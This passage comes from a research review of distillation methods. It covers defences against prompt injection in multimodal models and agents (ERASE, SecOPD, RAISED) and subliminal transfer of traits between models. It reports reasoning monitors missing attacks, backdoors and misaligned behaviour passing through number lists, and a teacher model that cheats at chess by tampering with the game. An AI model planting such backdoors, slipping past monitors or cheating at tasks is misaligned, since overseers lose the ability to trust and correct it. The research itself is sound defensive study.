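As a side effect of matching a teacher that never saw the injection, the student doesn't mention the injection in its reasoning, so a monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of an attack may find none.

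### Erasing the injected region

Hong and colleagues tested their method, ERASE, on questions about sound recordings, images and videos. The teacher reads the attacked file with the injected command blanked out. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered the user's question correctly.

| | Audio | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 60.6% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| Undefended, attacked | 25.9% | 42.6% | 20.2% |
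| ARGUS, attacked | 33.1% | 49.8% | 36.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign, attacked | 54.0% | 50.2% | 35.3% |
| SecOPD, attacked | 58.5% | 51.7% | 36.6% |
| ERASE, attacked | 60.1% | 54.1% | 39.4% |

All four defences brought attack success below 1%, so it can't be used to rank them. In audio, the undefended model fully obeyed only 8.5% of the injected commands, but its accuracy fell by 35 points, mostly because the commands distracted it rather than because it obeyed them. ARGUS, which adjusts the model's internal states while it runs, stopped the model from obeying the commands, but most of the accuracy loss remained.

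Hong's team measured the distraction as the KL divergence between each model's predictions on the attacked file and its predictions on the same file with the command blanked out, averaged over both directions. In audio, the divergence was 6.26 nats per token for the undefended model, 5.15 for ARGUS, 0.43 for Meta-SecAlign and 0.0095 for ERASE. Blanking out the command changed the most likely token at 67% of positions for the undefended model and 2% with ERASE.

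In the same experiment, Meta-SecAlign's predictions on the erased audio files moved 56.4 nats per token from the original model's, compared with 0.048 for ERASE. Yet Meta-SecAlign averaged 59.1% on six unrelated tests, slightly better than the original model's 58.5%, while ERASE averaged 57.8%. The team measured drift on answers written by the original model. A student that has learned to phrase its answers differently will give those exact words very low probability, even if its own answers are good. High drift therefore doesn't prove that a model has become less capable, although low drift is good evidence that it still behaves as it did.

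Using the original recording as the teacher's clean version, instead of the erased one, raised accuracy under attack from 60.1% to 61.0%. But the student then got 22.1% of words wrong when transcribing ordinary speech, up from 8.8%. This is probably because the attack inserts extra sound, so the attacked recording and the original differ in length, a mismatch that erasing avoids.

ERASE also worked when the team replaced the test commands, which had asked for a random string, with 75 more varied ones. At most 0.4% of attacks succeeded even partly on either of the two model sizes tested. However, none of these attacks was adapted to the defence. The method also needs training commands that can be cut out cleanly, which isn't possible when a command is mixed into useful speech or text.

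### Stored runs or the student's own responses

No experiment in these three papers compares training on stored teacher responses with training on student responses while keeping everything else equal. The closest comparison is between two systems that differ in nearly every respect.

| | RAISED | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Responses | stored teacher runs | written by the student |
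| Training data | 10,000 multi-step tool tasks | 19,000 single-turn text tasks |
| Student's prompts | half clean, half attacked | attacked |
| Per-step loss | forward KL, top 256 plus bucket | sampled token |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 39.5% to 1.0% | 26.7% to 4.7% |
| Utility under attack on AgentDojo | 64.0% to 80.5% | 74.0% to 79.8% |
| Trained attacker | no usable result | 9.0%, on text tasks |

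RAISED did better on AgentDojo, but it trained on tool use and SecOPD didn't. RAISED also uses stored runs, which is practical for agents because nobody has to execute a student's tool calls during training. SecOPD has better evidence that its training helps against determined attackers. That fits the argument that students need feedback on their own mistakes, but SecOPD's simpler task could explain it equally well.

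Hong and colleagues make a narrower comparison of two methods that both use student responses. ERASE, which matches full distributions, beat SecOPD, which scores only sampled tokens, by 1.3 to 2.8 points in five of six settings and lost the sixth by 0.8. Restricting ERASE's loss to the sampled token, as reported earlier, made its results 7 points worse in audio and 10 points worse in images. SecOPD nevertheless came within 1.6 and 2.4 points of ERASE on the same files, so implementation details can evidently matter as much as the form of the target.

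ERASE and SecOPD changed the model's predictions mainly at the positions most sensitive to the injection. On 3B audio, ERASE moved predictions by an average of 0.27 nats at the least sensitive quarter of positions and 11.6 nats at the most sensitive quarter. SecOPD moved them by 0.19 and 11.7 nats. Meta-SecAlign moved them by 70 to 80 nats in every quarter.

### Reworded prompts

Training a model to give the same answer when a prompt is reworded doesn't necessarily make the answer correct. Suppose a model answers A under six wordings of a question and B under four. Training it to answer A under all ten raises agreement to 100%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% if A is correct, but falls from 40% to zero if B is correct.

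Early work, such as the prompt perturbation consistency learning that Qiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoided the problem by using labels. The original paper compared both token-level distributions and averages, though Hejabi and colleagues mention only the token-level comparison and Sadrieh mentions only the averages. According to Hejabi and colleagues, the method recovered much of the performance that models lose when a prompt changes.

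Flip-Flop Consistency uses no labels and trains a model towards the majority answer across wordings of a prompt. On 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings each, it raised agreement between wordings by 11.62% on average. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 8.94% on average and improved on 9 of the 11 datasets. The spread of scores between wordings shrank by 3.29%.

Nearly all of the performance gain came from the hard target, the majority answer. Training on it alone raised F1 by 8.36%, so the term that aligns distributions added little more than half a point. Swarm distillation, which only pulls the distributions together, raised F1 by 1.40% and lowered agreement by 0.38%. Cao and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, with agreement rising and accuracy falling. Together, the results suggest that averaging all the wordings isn't a reliable way to improve both accuracy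 and agreement.

Hejabi and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on others. F1 rose in 74 of 80 such pairs, and agreement rose in 64. In another test, models trained on only 5 or 10 wordings became more consistent and more accurate on wordings they hadn't seen.

Sadrieh saw no such transfer with prompt perturbation consistency learning. The two studies used different losses and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, consistent outputs on familiar prompts aren't enough to show that a model has become insensitive to wording.

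The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one wording, and only the second with another. Both wordings score 50%, so the spread between them is zero, even though the wording determines whether each answer is correct. Sadrieh therefore measures how much the result for each example varies across wordings. None of the existing training methods he tested reliably reduced this variation. Training on many paraphrases gave the best accuracy.

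He traces some of the difficulty to the gradients. When a model trains on several wordings of an example at once, at least two of their gradients have opposite signs on 57% of the trainable parameters, and averaging cancels about a fifth of the total gradient. His two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, resolve each conflict by averaging only the entries with the majority sign. If three wordings give gradients of 3, 2 and −4 for one parameter, the plain average is 0.33, while the average of the two positive entries is 2.5. Prompt-TIES first drops the smallest entries, and Prompt-DARE drops entries at random and rescales the rest. In models where training adjusted all the weights, the methods nearly halved the variation per example, with little loss of accuracy and without comparing any output distributions.

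## How closely a student reproduces its teacher's distribution

A student trained to match its teacher on one set of inputs may not match it on others. Researchers call the closeness of the match fidelity. They distinguish it from accuracy, since a student can be more accurate than its teacher by disagreeing where the teacher is wrong. Researchers disagree about how much fidelity distillation produces. Some argue that soft targets pass on the function the teacher learned, including its behaviour on inputs the student never saw. Others argue that students improve for other reasons and often remain quite different from their teachers.

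Most of the evidence comes from ordinary distillation, where the student starts with different weights from its teacher and is often smaller. In invariance training, the student starts as a copy of its teacher, which removes some of the obstacles to matching it closely.

### The case for each side

The argument for transfer is clearest for a linear model. Suppose a teacher takes a single number $x$ as input and its logit for "yes" is $2x - 1$. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.27 at $x = 0$ and 0.73 at $x = 1$. A student trained only on the labels "no" and "yes" for these two inputs can put its decision boundary anywhere from 0 to 1. A student that matches the probabilities, however, must recover the slope of 2 and the intercept of −1, because only one line passes through both logits. It will then give the same probability as the teacher for every input, such as 0.993 at $x = 3$.

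*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument. If a linear teacher has $m$ input features, its soft targets on $m+1$ suitable examples determine it exactly, while the labels alone are compatible with many models. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but each soft target still indicates how far an input lies from the teacher's decision boundary, and many such distances limit where the student can put its own boundary.

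The argument against transfer starts from self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher and sometimes becomes more accurate. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that this is possible only because the student fails to copy the teacher exactly, since a perfect copy would make all the same mistakes. Some researchers attribute the improvement to a side effect of soft targets, which discourage a student from becoming too certain. Label smoothing has a similar effect without a teacher, by moving a little probability from the correct label to all the others.

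### Self-distillation on CIFAR-100

Stanton's team measured fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models have the same most likely class, and average forward KL compares their full distributions. Agreement needs a baseline because accurate models often agree even when they have no connection. For example, a model that is right on 75% of inputs must agree with one that is right on 95% at least 70% of the time. The team therefore also distilled students from a separately trained teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

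For an easy task, the team trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, then distilled it into a network with the same architecture using hundreds of thousands of images. The student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images.

The result changed with a larger network, ResNet-56, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, so at least one setting of its weights would have matched the teacher perfectly. The team trained it only on the teacher's probabilities, without the true labels, and added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. Adding more images raised the student's agreement with the teacher on test images, but it stayed below 80%. The student was more accurate than the teacher when few synthetic images were used, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as more were added.

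This trade-off depends on the teacher, because copying it more closely helps when it is more accurate than the student. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which is more accurate than any one of them, adding images raised both the student's fidelity and its accuracy.

### Data coverage and optimisation

A student could have low fidelity to its teacher on test inputs because the training inputs don't determine how the teacher behaves on other inputs, or because the student fails to match the teacher even on the training inputs.

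Stanton and colleagues tested the first explanation, insufficient coverage, by showing the student more varied images. Their best method, which blends pairs of images, gave 86% agreement with an ensemble of five networks, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops. Insufficient coverage therefore explained little of the gap.

The experiments gave more support to the second explanation. With 50,000 synthetic images, the self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of the images it was training on. With a heavy combination of rotations, flips and colour changes, agreement fell to about 60%. Varied data therefore helped to specify the right function, but made it harder to find through training.

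A simpler experiment with a smaller network, ResNet-20, showed how much the starting point matters. After 300 passes over the data, a student with random initial weights agreed with its teacher on 79% of training images. After 5,000 passes, it agreed on 83%. The team then started students at mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

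At $\lambda = 0.25$ or below, the trained student matched the teacher poorly. At $\lambda = 0.375$, it agreed with the teacher nearly 100% of the time. Starting the student from the teacher's initial, untrained weights made no difference. Those students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with unrelated starting weights.

### When the student has less data

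In Stanton's self-distillation experiments, the student trained on at least as many images as the teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) instead trained a teacher on a full dataset and pairs of students on a fraction of it. One student in each pair trained on the true labels and the other on the teacher's probabilities. The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-100 of the student trained on labels, and the percentage points that label smoothing or distillation added.

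| Share of training images | Labels | Label smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Label smoothing added about half a point at every size, so it can't account for the gain of 25 points. The gain more likely comes from information that the teacher's probabilities carry from images the student never saw. Replacing those probabilities with hard labels also reduced the gains, most when data were scarce.

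Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the students that gained most in accuracy also gained most in agreement with the teacher, though none reached 100% agreement. They conclude that moving closer to the teacher accounts for much of the benefit, even if a perfect match isn't necessary. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student whose accuracy rises from 35% to 61% will agree more often with any accurate model, and they measured the gain in agreement against a student trained on labels. Comparing against a student of another teacher, as Stanton did, would have separated the effect of matching the teacher from the effect of higher accuracy.

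*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of classifiers for particle collisions, found direct evidence of copying. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from teacher to student in all 30 pairs tested, by more than half on average. Where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes, although overall it removed many more mistakes than it added. Size still limited copying, as distillation brought one student with a thousand parameters no closer to its teacher.

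### Language models

In Lanzillotta's experiments, language models also predicted text better after distillation when data were scarce. But distillation moved the internal features of image classifiers closer to the teacher's, while it often left those of language models further from the teacher's than ordinary training did, so results from image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

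Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models into smaller ones of the same family. Distillation helped the smallest students most. It raised the average mathematics score by 10.4% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The team then tested whether students that agreed more with their teachers performed better. They found no significant correlation on four of six mathematics tests and a negative correlation on the other two (−0.63 and −0.37). The variable labeled "student performance" in the tables seems to be the improvement from distillation, since it falls as the models get larger. If so, agreement didn't predict which students would improve, but accurate students could still agree with their teachers. One student agreed with a 14-billion-parameter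 teacher on 94.5% of answers in one of the tests with a negative correlation.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared students' and teachers' written reasoning using BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words. This score had almost no correlation with performance either. But two samples from the same model can use different words, so a low BLEU score doesn't show that the models' distributions differ.

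One experiment added Gaussian noise to the teacher's logits before distillation to test how much its exact probabilities matter. At a noise level $\sigma$ of 1, a 1.5-billion-parameter student's mathematics score fell by 3.6%. At a level of 5, a 0.5-billion-parameter student's score fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the noise multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by an average of $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$, which is 1.65 at the lower level and about 270,000 at the higher one. At the higher level, tokens that together held 0.00001 of the probability could receive most of it. The students therefore tolerated errors in the exact probabilities as long as the likely tokens stayed likely. This fits the view that a student can be accurate without copying its teacher closely, but it doesn't mean that the student ignores the teacher.

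Coverage may be a larger obstacle for language models than it was in Stanton's image experiments, because no dataset contains more than a tiny part of the text a model might read. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one reason a student can predict text about as well as its teacher and still differ in truthfulness or ethical judgement. Questions on those subjects may be rare in the training text, and a small student will mainly learn common patterns. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) gives some evidence that coverage matters. Early in training, both models read deliberately altered inputs, and the student learned to match the teacher's predictions on them. All three kinds of alteration produced better students than distillation on clean text alone.

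### Fidelity over whole responses

A student can agree with its teacher on the next token or the final answer and still produce a different range of responses. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) compared the two ranges after distilling GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. Cui and Pei sampled responses from both models, converted each response to a vector representing its meaning, and used the spread of the vectors to measure how varied the responses were.

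The experiments used hard targets, with one sampled response per question in the standard set-up. In one experiment, the students' responses varied less than the teacher's, which the paper attributes to training on only one of the many responses the teacher could have given. In another, where all the students trained on the same responses, their responses varied slightly more than the teacher's. The paper calls that difference negligible, but the two results leave it unclear how reliably training on a single response per question makes a student's responses less varied.

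Training on several responses per question helped more consistently. The correlation between the teacher's and the student's variation ($R^2$) rose from 0.071 with one response to 0.109 with three and 0.138 with five. All three values are low, and the extra responses also added training text, which may explain some of the gain. BCT usually stores one response per prompt, so it may also reproduce little of the teacher's variation.

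The range of a model's responses matters when people use it to measure uncertainty. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a student to predict how widely a teacher's answers to a prompt will vary, in order to detect made-up answers. Across models and settings, students that ranked prompts more like the teacher were also better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.65. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that preserving the teacher's test score isn't evidence that the student reproduces the teacher faithfully.

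### Whether students inherit invariances

A model is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. Ojha and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with randomly altered colours, then distilled it into a smaller network that was trained only on pictures with normal colours. To test both models for invariance, they altered the colours of 50,000 images and measured how often each model kept its original prediction.

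| | Same prediction after the colour change |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.5% |
| Student trained without a teacher | 71.3% |
| Student trained to match the teacher's probabilities | 82.1% |

Distillation closed about half the gap, although neither the data nor the loss involved colour changes. Students of a teacher that wasn't trained on altered colours scored considerably lower, so the improvement didn't come from distillation in general.

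The students also inherited weaknesses from their teachers. Images designed to fool one teacher fooled a student trained without it 44.2% of the time, and fooled students distilled from it 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the method. In another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and undistilled students about equally often. Transfer was much weaker when the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network, which processes images differently.

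Ojha's team also responds to Stanton's doubts. On familiar kinds of image, a student and a teacher agree at least 75% of the time without distillation, which leaves little room for improvement. On images reduced to their edges, which neither had trained on, some forms of distillation raised agreement from 12% to at least 30%. Fidelity measured on ordinary test data could therefore understate what a student has learned from its teacher, although 30% agreement is still far from reproducing the teacher's function.

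### Robustness to deliberate attacks

An attacker looks for the worst change to an input, so robustness to attack is a harder property to inherit. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled image classifiers that could withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. They trained some students to match the teacher on clean images only, and others to match the teacher's clean-image probabilities when given attacked versions of the same images. The second procedure is invariance training with images instead of prompts.

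The table gives accuracy under attack. The student was always the same small network, MobileNetV2.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, clean images only | Student, attacked images with clean targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| Robust WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% |
| Robust WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 44.6% |

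When trained on clean images only, the student inherited most of one teacher's robustness and almost none of another's. (The last student in the CIFAR-100 row also trained on true labels, with a small weight.) Later work confirms that the choice of teacher matters. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that some of the most robust teachers produced fragile students, and that differences in size didn't fully explain this. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) changed the distillation method and preserved robustness even when the teacher and student had different architectures.

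The last row is the most relevant to language models. The ordinary teacher failed on every attacked image, yet its student withstood 44.6% of attacks. The student learned this robustness from the pairs, and the teacher supplied only the right response to a clean image. This is also why the student in the first row could become more robust than its teacher.

One test suggests that language models with similar outputs can differ internally. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compared a teacher and student on 200 short factual questions, and their outputs had an alignment score of 0.98. For 1.89% of the student's internal components, removing that component alone lowered performance by more than 10%, and the same was true of 0.66% of the teacher's. This measures resistance to internal damage, though, and a model that is fragile in this way could still handle changed prompts well.

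### Starting from a copy of the teacher

Before invariance training, the student matches the teacher exactly on every clean prompt, so its fidelity on those prompts can only stay the same or fall. Fidelity on perturbed prompts starts low, and it is an open question whether training raises it for perturbations that weren't in the training set.

In Stanton's experiment with mixed weights, students that started near the teacher reached almost perfect agreement with it. This suggests that optimisation should be a smaller obstacle in invariance training, where the student starts from the teacher's weights. But Stanton's students received the same inputs as the teacher, so the teacher's weights were a perfect solution. In invariance training they are not, because the teacher's output depends on the text the student has to ignore. The student's weights therefore have to move away from the teacher's,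 by a distance that isn't known in advance.

A linear model shows what can go wrong even when optimisation succeeds. Let a vector $x$ represent each clean prompt, and let $w \cdot x$ be the model's preference for option C over option B in logits, where $w$ holds its weights. A user's remark in favour of C adds a vector $\delta$ to the prompt and raises the preference by $w \cdot \delta = 2.8$, the size of the shift in the metals example. The student trains on $n$ questions with the remark attached until its preferences equal the teacher's on the clean versions. If all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, gradient descent from the teacher's weights ends at

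$$w' = w - \frac{2.8}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i + \delta)$$

The training loss is then zero for any number of questions $n$. But the remark still raises the student's preference for C by $2.8/(n+1)$, and the student compensates by lowering its preference for C by the same amount on each clean training prompt. Both errors are 1.4 with one question and 0.028 with 99. Adding the clean prompts to the student's inputs removes both errors even when $n = 1$, because the student can no longer compensate and has to stop responding to the remark.

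Suppose that a differently worded remark, $\delta'$, also raised the preference by 2.8 before training, and that the cosine of the angle between $\delta'$ and $\delta$ is $c$. After training on many questions with $\delta$, $\delta'$ still raises the preference by about $2.8(1-c)$. If the model represents the two remarks almost identically, $c$ is close to 1 and the student ignores both. If $c$ is 0.5, $\delta'$ keeps half its effect, and if $c$ is zero, it keeps all of it. Training on more varied remarks reduces the remaining effect, but adding more questions with the same remark does not.

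Language models aren't linear, but Chua and colleagues got wider transfer from many paraphrases, which fits this pattern. Agreement between student and teacher can also extend well beyond the training examples, as it did for RAISED on AgentDojo's attacks.

On CIFAR-10, Goldblum's student model of the robust WideResNet was trained against attacks that searched for a harmful change in 10 steps. Its accuracy was 50.4% against a 20-step search and 50.0% against a 1,000-step one, but all of these attacks had the same limit on how much they could alter each pixel. Prompts have no comparable limit, so a stronger attacker can look for new kinds of perturbation as well as better examples of familiar ones.

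## What soft outputs transfer beyond the matched behaviour

Matching a teacher's outputs can transfer more than the developer intended, because a student can acquire traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the outputs it trained on. It can also transfer less, since a student can match its teacher's outputs almost perfectly and still keep a skill that the teacher never had. Both results come from research outside invariance training, and what they imply for it depends largely on the student's starting weights.

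### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues, whose paper appeared in Nature in April 2026, call the first effect subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Create a teacher by giving a model a system prompt that makes it love owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune the original model on these lists, without the owl prompt.
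4. Ask the fine-tuned model for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before, although it trained only on numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the experiment with 30,000 lists for each of several animals. After training on lists from a prompted teacher, their Llama model named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time. Harmful traits can also spread this way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a student on number lists from a teacher prompted to be malicious, and 29.55% of the student's responses were then misaligned.

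The lists carry a signal because the system prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. Liu's team measures this with a preference gap, which for a list $y$ and a single neutral prompt is

$$G(y) = \log P_{\text{owl}}(y) - \log P_{\text{neutral}}(y).$$

The average gap over the lists that the owl-prompted teacher writes equals the KL divergence from the owl-prompted distribution to the neutral one. This average is therefore positive whenever the prompt changes the teacher's distribution over lists at all, even if no single list looks unusual.

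Each example has only a weak effect. Across four settings, an example's gap correlated at 0.05 to 0.27 with how far one training step on it moved the student towards the trait. The team then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with its student's total movement. Averaging over groups reduces noise and would raise the correlation anyway, but the result is consistent with many small effects adding up.

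The effect usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in experiments by Cloud's team. Dubiński's team saw the same limit with a Qwen teacher trained to count letters. A Nemotron student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% before training. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

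### A gradient step towards the teacher

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L$, for example one that rewards a preference for owls:

$$\Delta_T = -\alpha \nabla L(\theta_0)$$

Now give both models an unrelated input, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The teacher's logits differ from the student's by about $\delta = J\Delta_T$. The student then takes a small gradient step to match the teacher's output on this input. With forward KL as the matching loss, the step is approximately

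$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top H J \Delta_T, \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(q) - qq^\top,$$

where $q$ is the student's next-token distribution and $\eta$ is its learning rate. Comparing the directions of the two steps gives

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \delta^\top H \delta = \eta\, \mathrm{Var}_q(\delta) \ge 0,$$

because $\delta^\top H \delta$ is the variance of the logit changes when tokens are drawn from $q$. A variance can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. Its loss on the owl task changes by about $-\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T/\alpha$, which is zero or less. The input can be anything, including a list of numbers. The student's loss stays the same, to this approximation, only if its step happens to be at right angles to the teacher's, as when the teacher's output on that input hasn't changed.

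Small effects from many unrelated outputs can add up. Suppose the trait increases along one direction in the space of weights, and an unrelated output increases along another, with a cosine of 0.1 between them. If the teacher moves one unit along the trait direction, the unrelated output rises by 0.1. To match it, the student moves 0.1 units along the second direction, which raises its own trait by 0.01. If the cosine were −0.1, the output would fall and the student would move the opposite way along the second direction, which would still raise the trait by 0.01. Thirty such outputs, with directions at right angles to one another, would give the student 30% of the teacher's change in the trait.

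In a student with a different base model, the angle between the two directions is different. If their cosine were −0.1 in the teacher and 0.1 in the student, matching the output would lower the trait by 0.01. Over many outputs, increases and decreases in the trait would tend to cancel.

The theorem covers one small step and doesn't establish how much of a trait will transfer. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, but an owl prompt doesn't change them. Hadley and Gultepe found some experimental evidence that shared weights matter. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student, which made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If the numbers carried a meaningful association with the animal, the noise should have obscured it. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the signal depends partly on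 accidental connections shared by the two models.

### Skills, backdoors and the form of the target

A preference for owls is simple enough to produce with a prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex traits also transfer. In their hardest test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights that maps four integers to four others. Teaching this to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model took 50,000 examples.

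The teacher then continued 250,000 short word lists and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The team removed any text that contained digits or words related to the task, and any such tokens from the soft targets. It trained one student on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position and another on the sampled text alone.

The table includes three other traits. The backdoor made the teacher answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and the last trait was a tendency to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game. The measure for the random network is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain.

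| | Original model | Student, soft targets | Student, sampled text | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, $R^2$ | almost no usable answers | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Letter counting, accuracy | 27.3% | | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| French after a woman's name | | 23.5% | 8.5% (peak 17.0%) | 95.5% |
| Attempts to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | | nearly 100% |

On the random network, the student with soft targets did better than the best linear formula, which scored 0.27, so it had learned something about the network's nonlinear behaviour from text that never mentioned it. This was the best result from three random networks. On the other two, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula.

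The student trained on sampled text learned to answer with four integers every time, but the integers were no better than a constant guess. With unlimited fresh samples, hard and soft targets would give the same average gradient, but this student trained on the same samples 20 times, so a weak signal in the teacher's probabilities was probably lost in the sampling noise.

Sampled text alone can transfer a skill if the original model already has some of it. The letter-counting student improved after training on just 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions. Students trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

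The backdoor students trained on number lists that contained neither names nor French, and they never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name. Training on soft targets transferred the backdoor with 90,000 lists. The sampled-text version used 4.5 million, and its student first answered in French after about 3.4 million. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two teachers got their backdoors in different ways and the two students trained different sets of added weights.

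Transfer also depended on which weights the team trained. For the main backdoor students, the team trained only matrices added to the attention layers. When it also added matrices of the same rank to the other layers of both teacher and student, the student answered in French at most 1% of the time. The paper therefore shows that complex traits can transfer, but not how often they would in ordinary distillation.

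### Memorised facts the student never saw

Soft targets can also reveal individual facts. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025), Behrens and Zdeborová trained a GPT-2 teacher to memorise 6,000 random sequences of numbers, each paired with a label chosen at random from 1,000 possibilities. Because the data has no pattern, a model can reliably predict a label only if it has learned it. They trained students on the teacher's soft labels for part of the set and tested them on the rest.

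| Share of the set the student saw | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

A linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose each input has 1,000 features. Behrens and Zdeborová cite a result that a linear teacher can then memorise up to about 2,000 random yes-or-no labels. If the teacher memorises 1,500 and the student gets its logits for 1,200 of those inputs, the student has 1,200 equations in 1,000 unknown weights. It can solve for the teacher's weights exactly and so label the other 300 inputs correctly. A student given only the 1,200 yes-or-no labels would do little better than guessing on those 300.

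This kind of leakage can happen without shared starting weights, but it requires enough soft labels, on inputs similar enough to the hidden ones, to determine how the teacher computes its answers. The GPT-2 students' soft labels did not meet this requirement, since no student recovered all the held-out labels.

Lowering the temperature makes soft labels more like hard ones and removes the extra information. In smaller networks, setting the lowest probabilities to zero also reduced accuracy on the hidden labels, so Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that keeping only the top few probabilities would prevent much of the leakage. But truncation isn't a general safeguard, because Dubiński's students acquired their skills and backdoors from the top 32 tokens or fewer.

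### Traits in correct answers to ordinary questions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used step-by-step answers to science and reasoning questions, which are much closer than lists of numbers to what developers use to distil models in practice. They made two teachers from one Qwen3-32B model, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal and one less willing. They kept only questions that both teachers, the original model and a control model answered correctly. The students came from different base models.

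They then tested the students on scenarios in which a manager must choose between a goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model avoids the harmful option.

| | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance after training on the cautious teacher's answers | 58.7% | 51.5% |
| Harm avoidance after training on the other teacher's answers | 31.0% | 28.1% |
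| Gap | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Gap when training skips divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Gap when the student writes and the teacher only scores | 7.4 points | 9.1 points |

The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so the students picked up most of the difference from answers unrelated to the scenarios. Divergence tokens are the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words after the same prefix. Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap between the students, while leaving out the same number of other tokens did not. The gap also remained when a third model rewrote all the answers.

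The last row comes from on-policy training with reverse KL, so those students never trained on text written by the teacher. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant for both students.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that subliminal learning needs a shared base model. One possible explanation is that prose can carry a trait in two ways. Accidental connections inside a network can pass on a trait only to a model that shares them, but cautious wording could have similar associations in any model trained on human writing. This would also explain why the trait survived rewriting, whereas Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers in a subliminal dataset destroys the signal. Tang and Yen didn't test this explanation.

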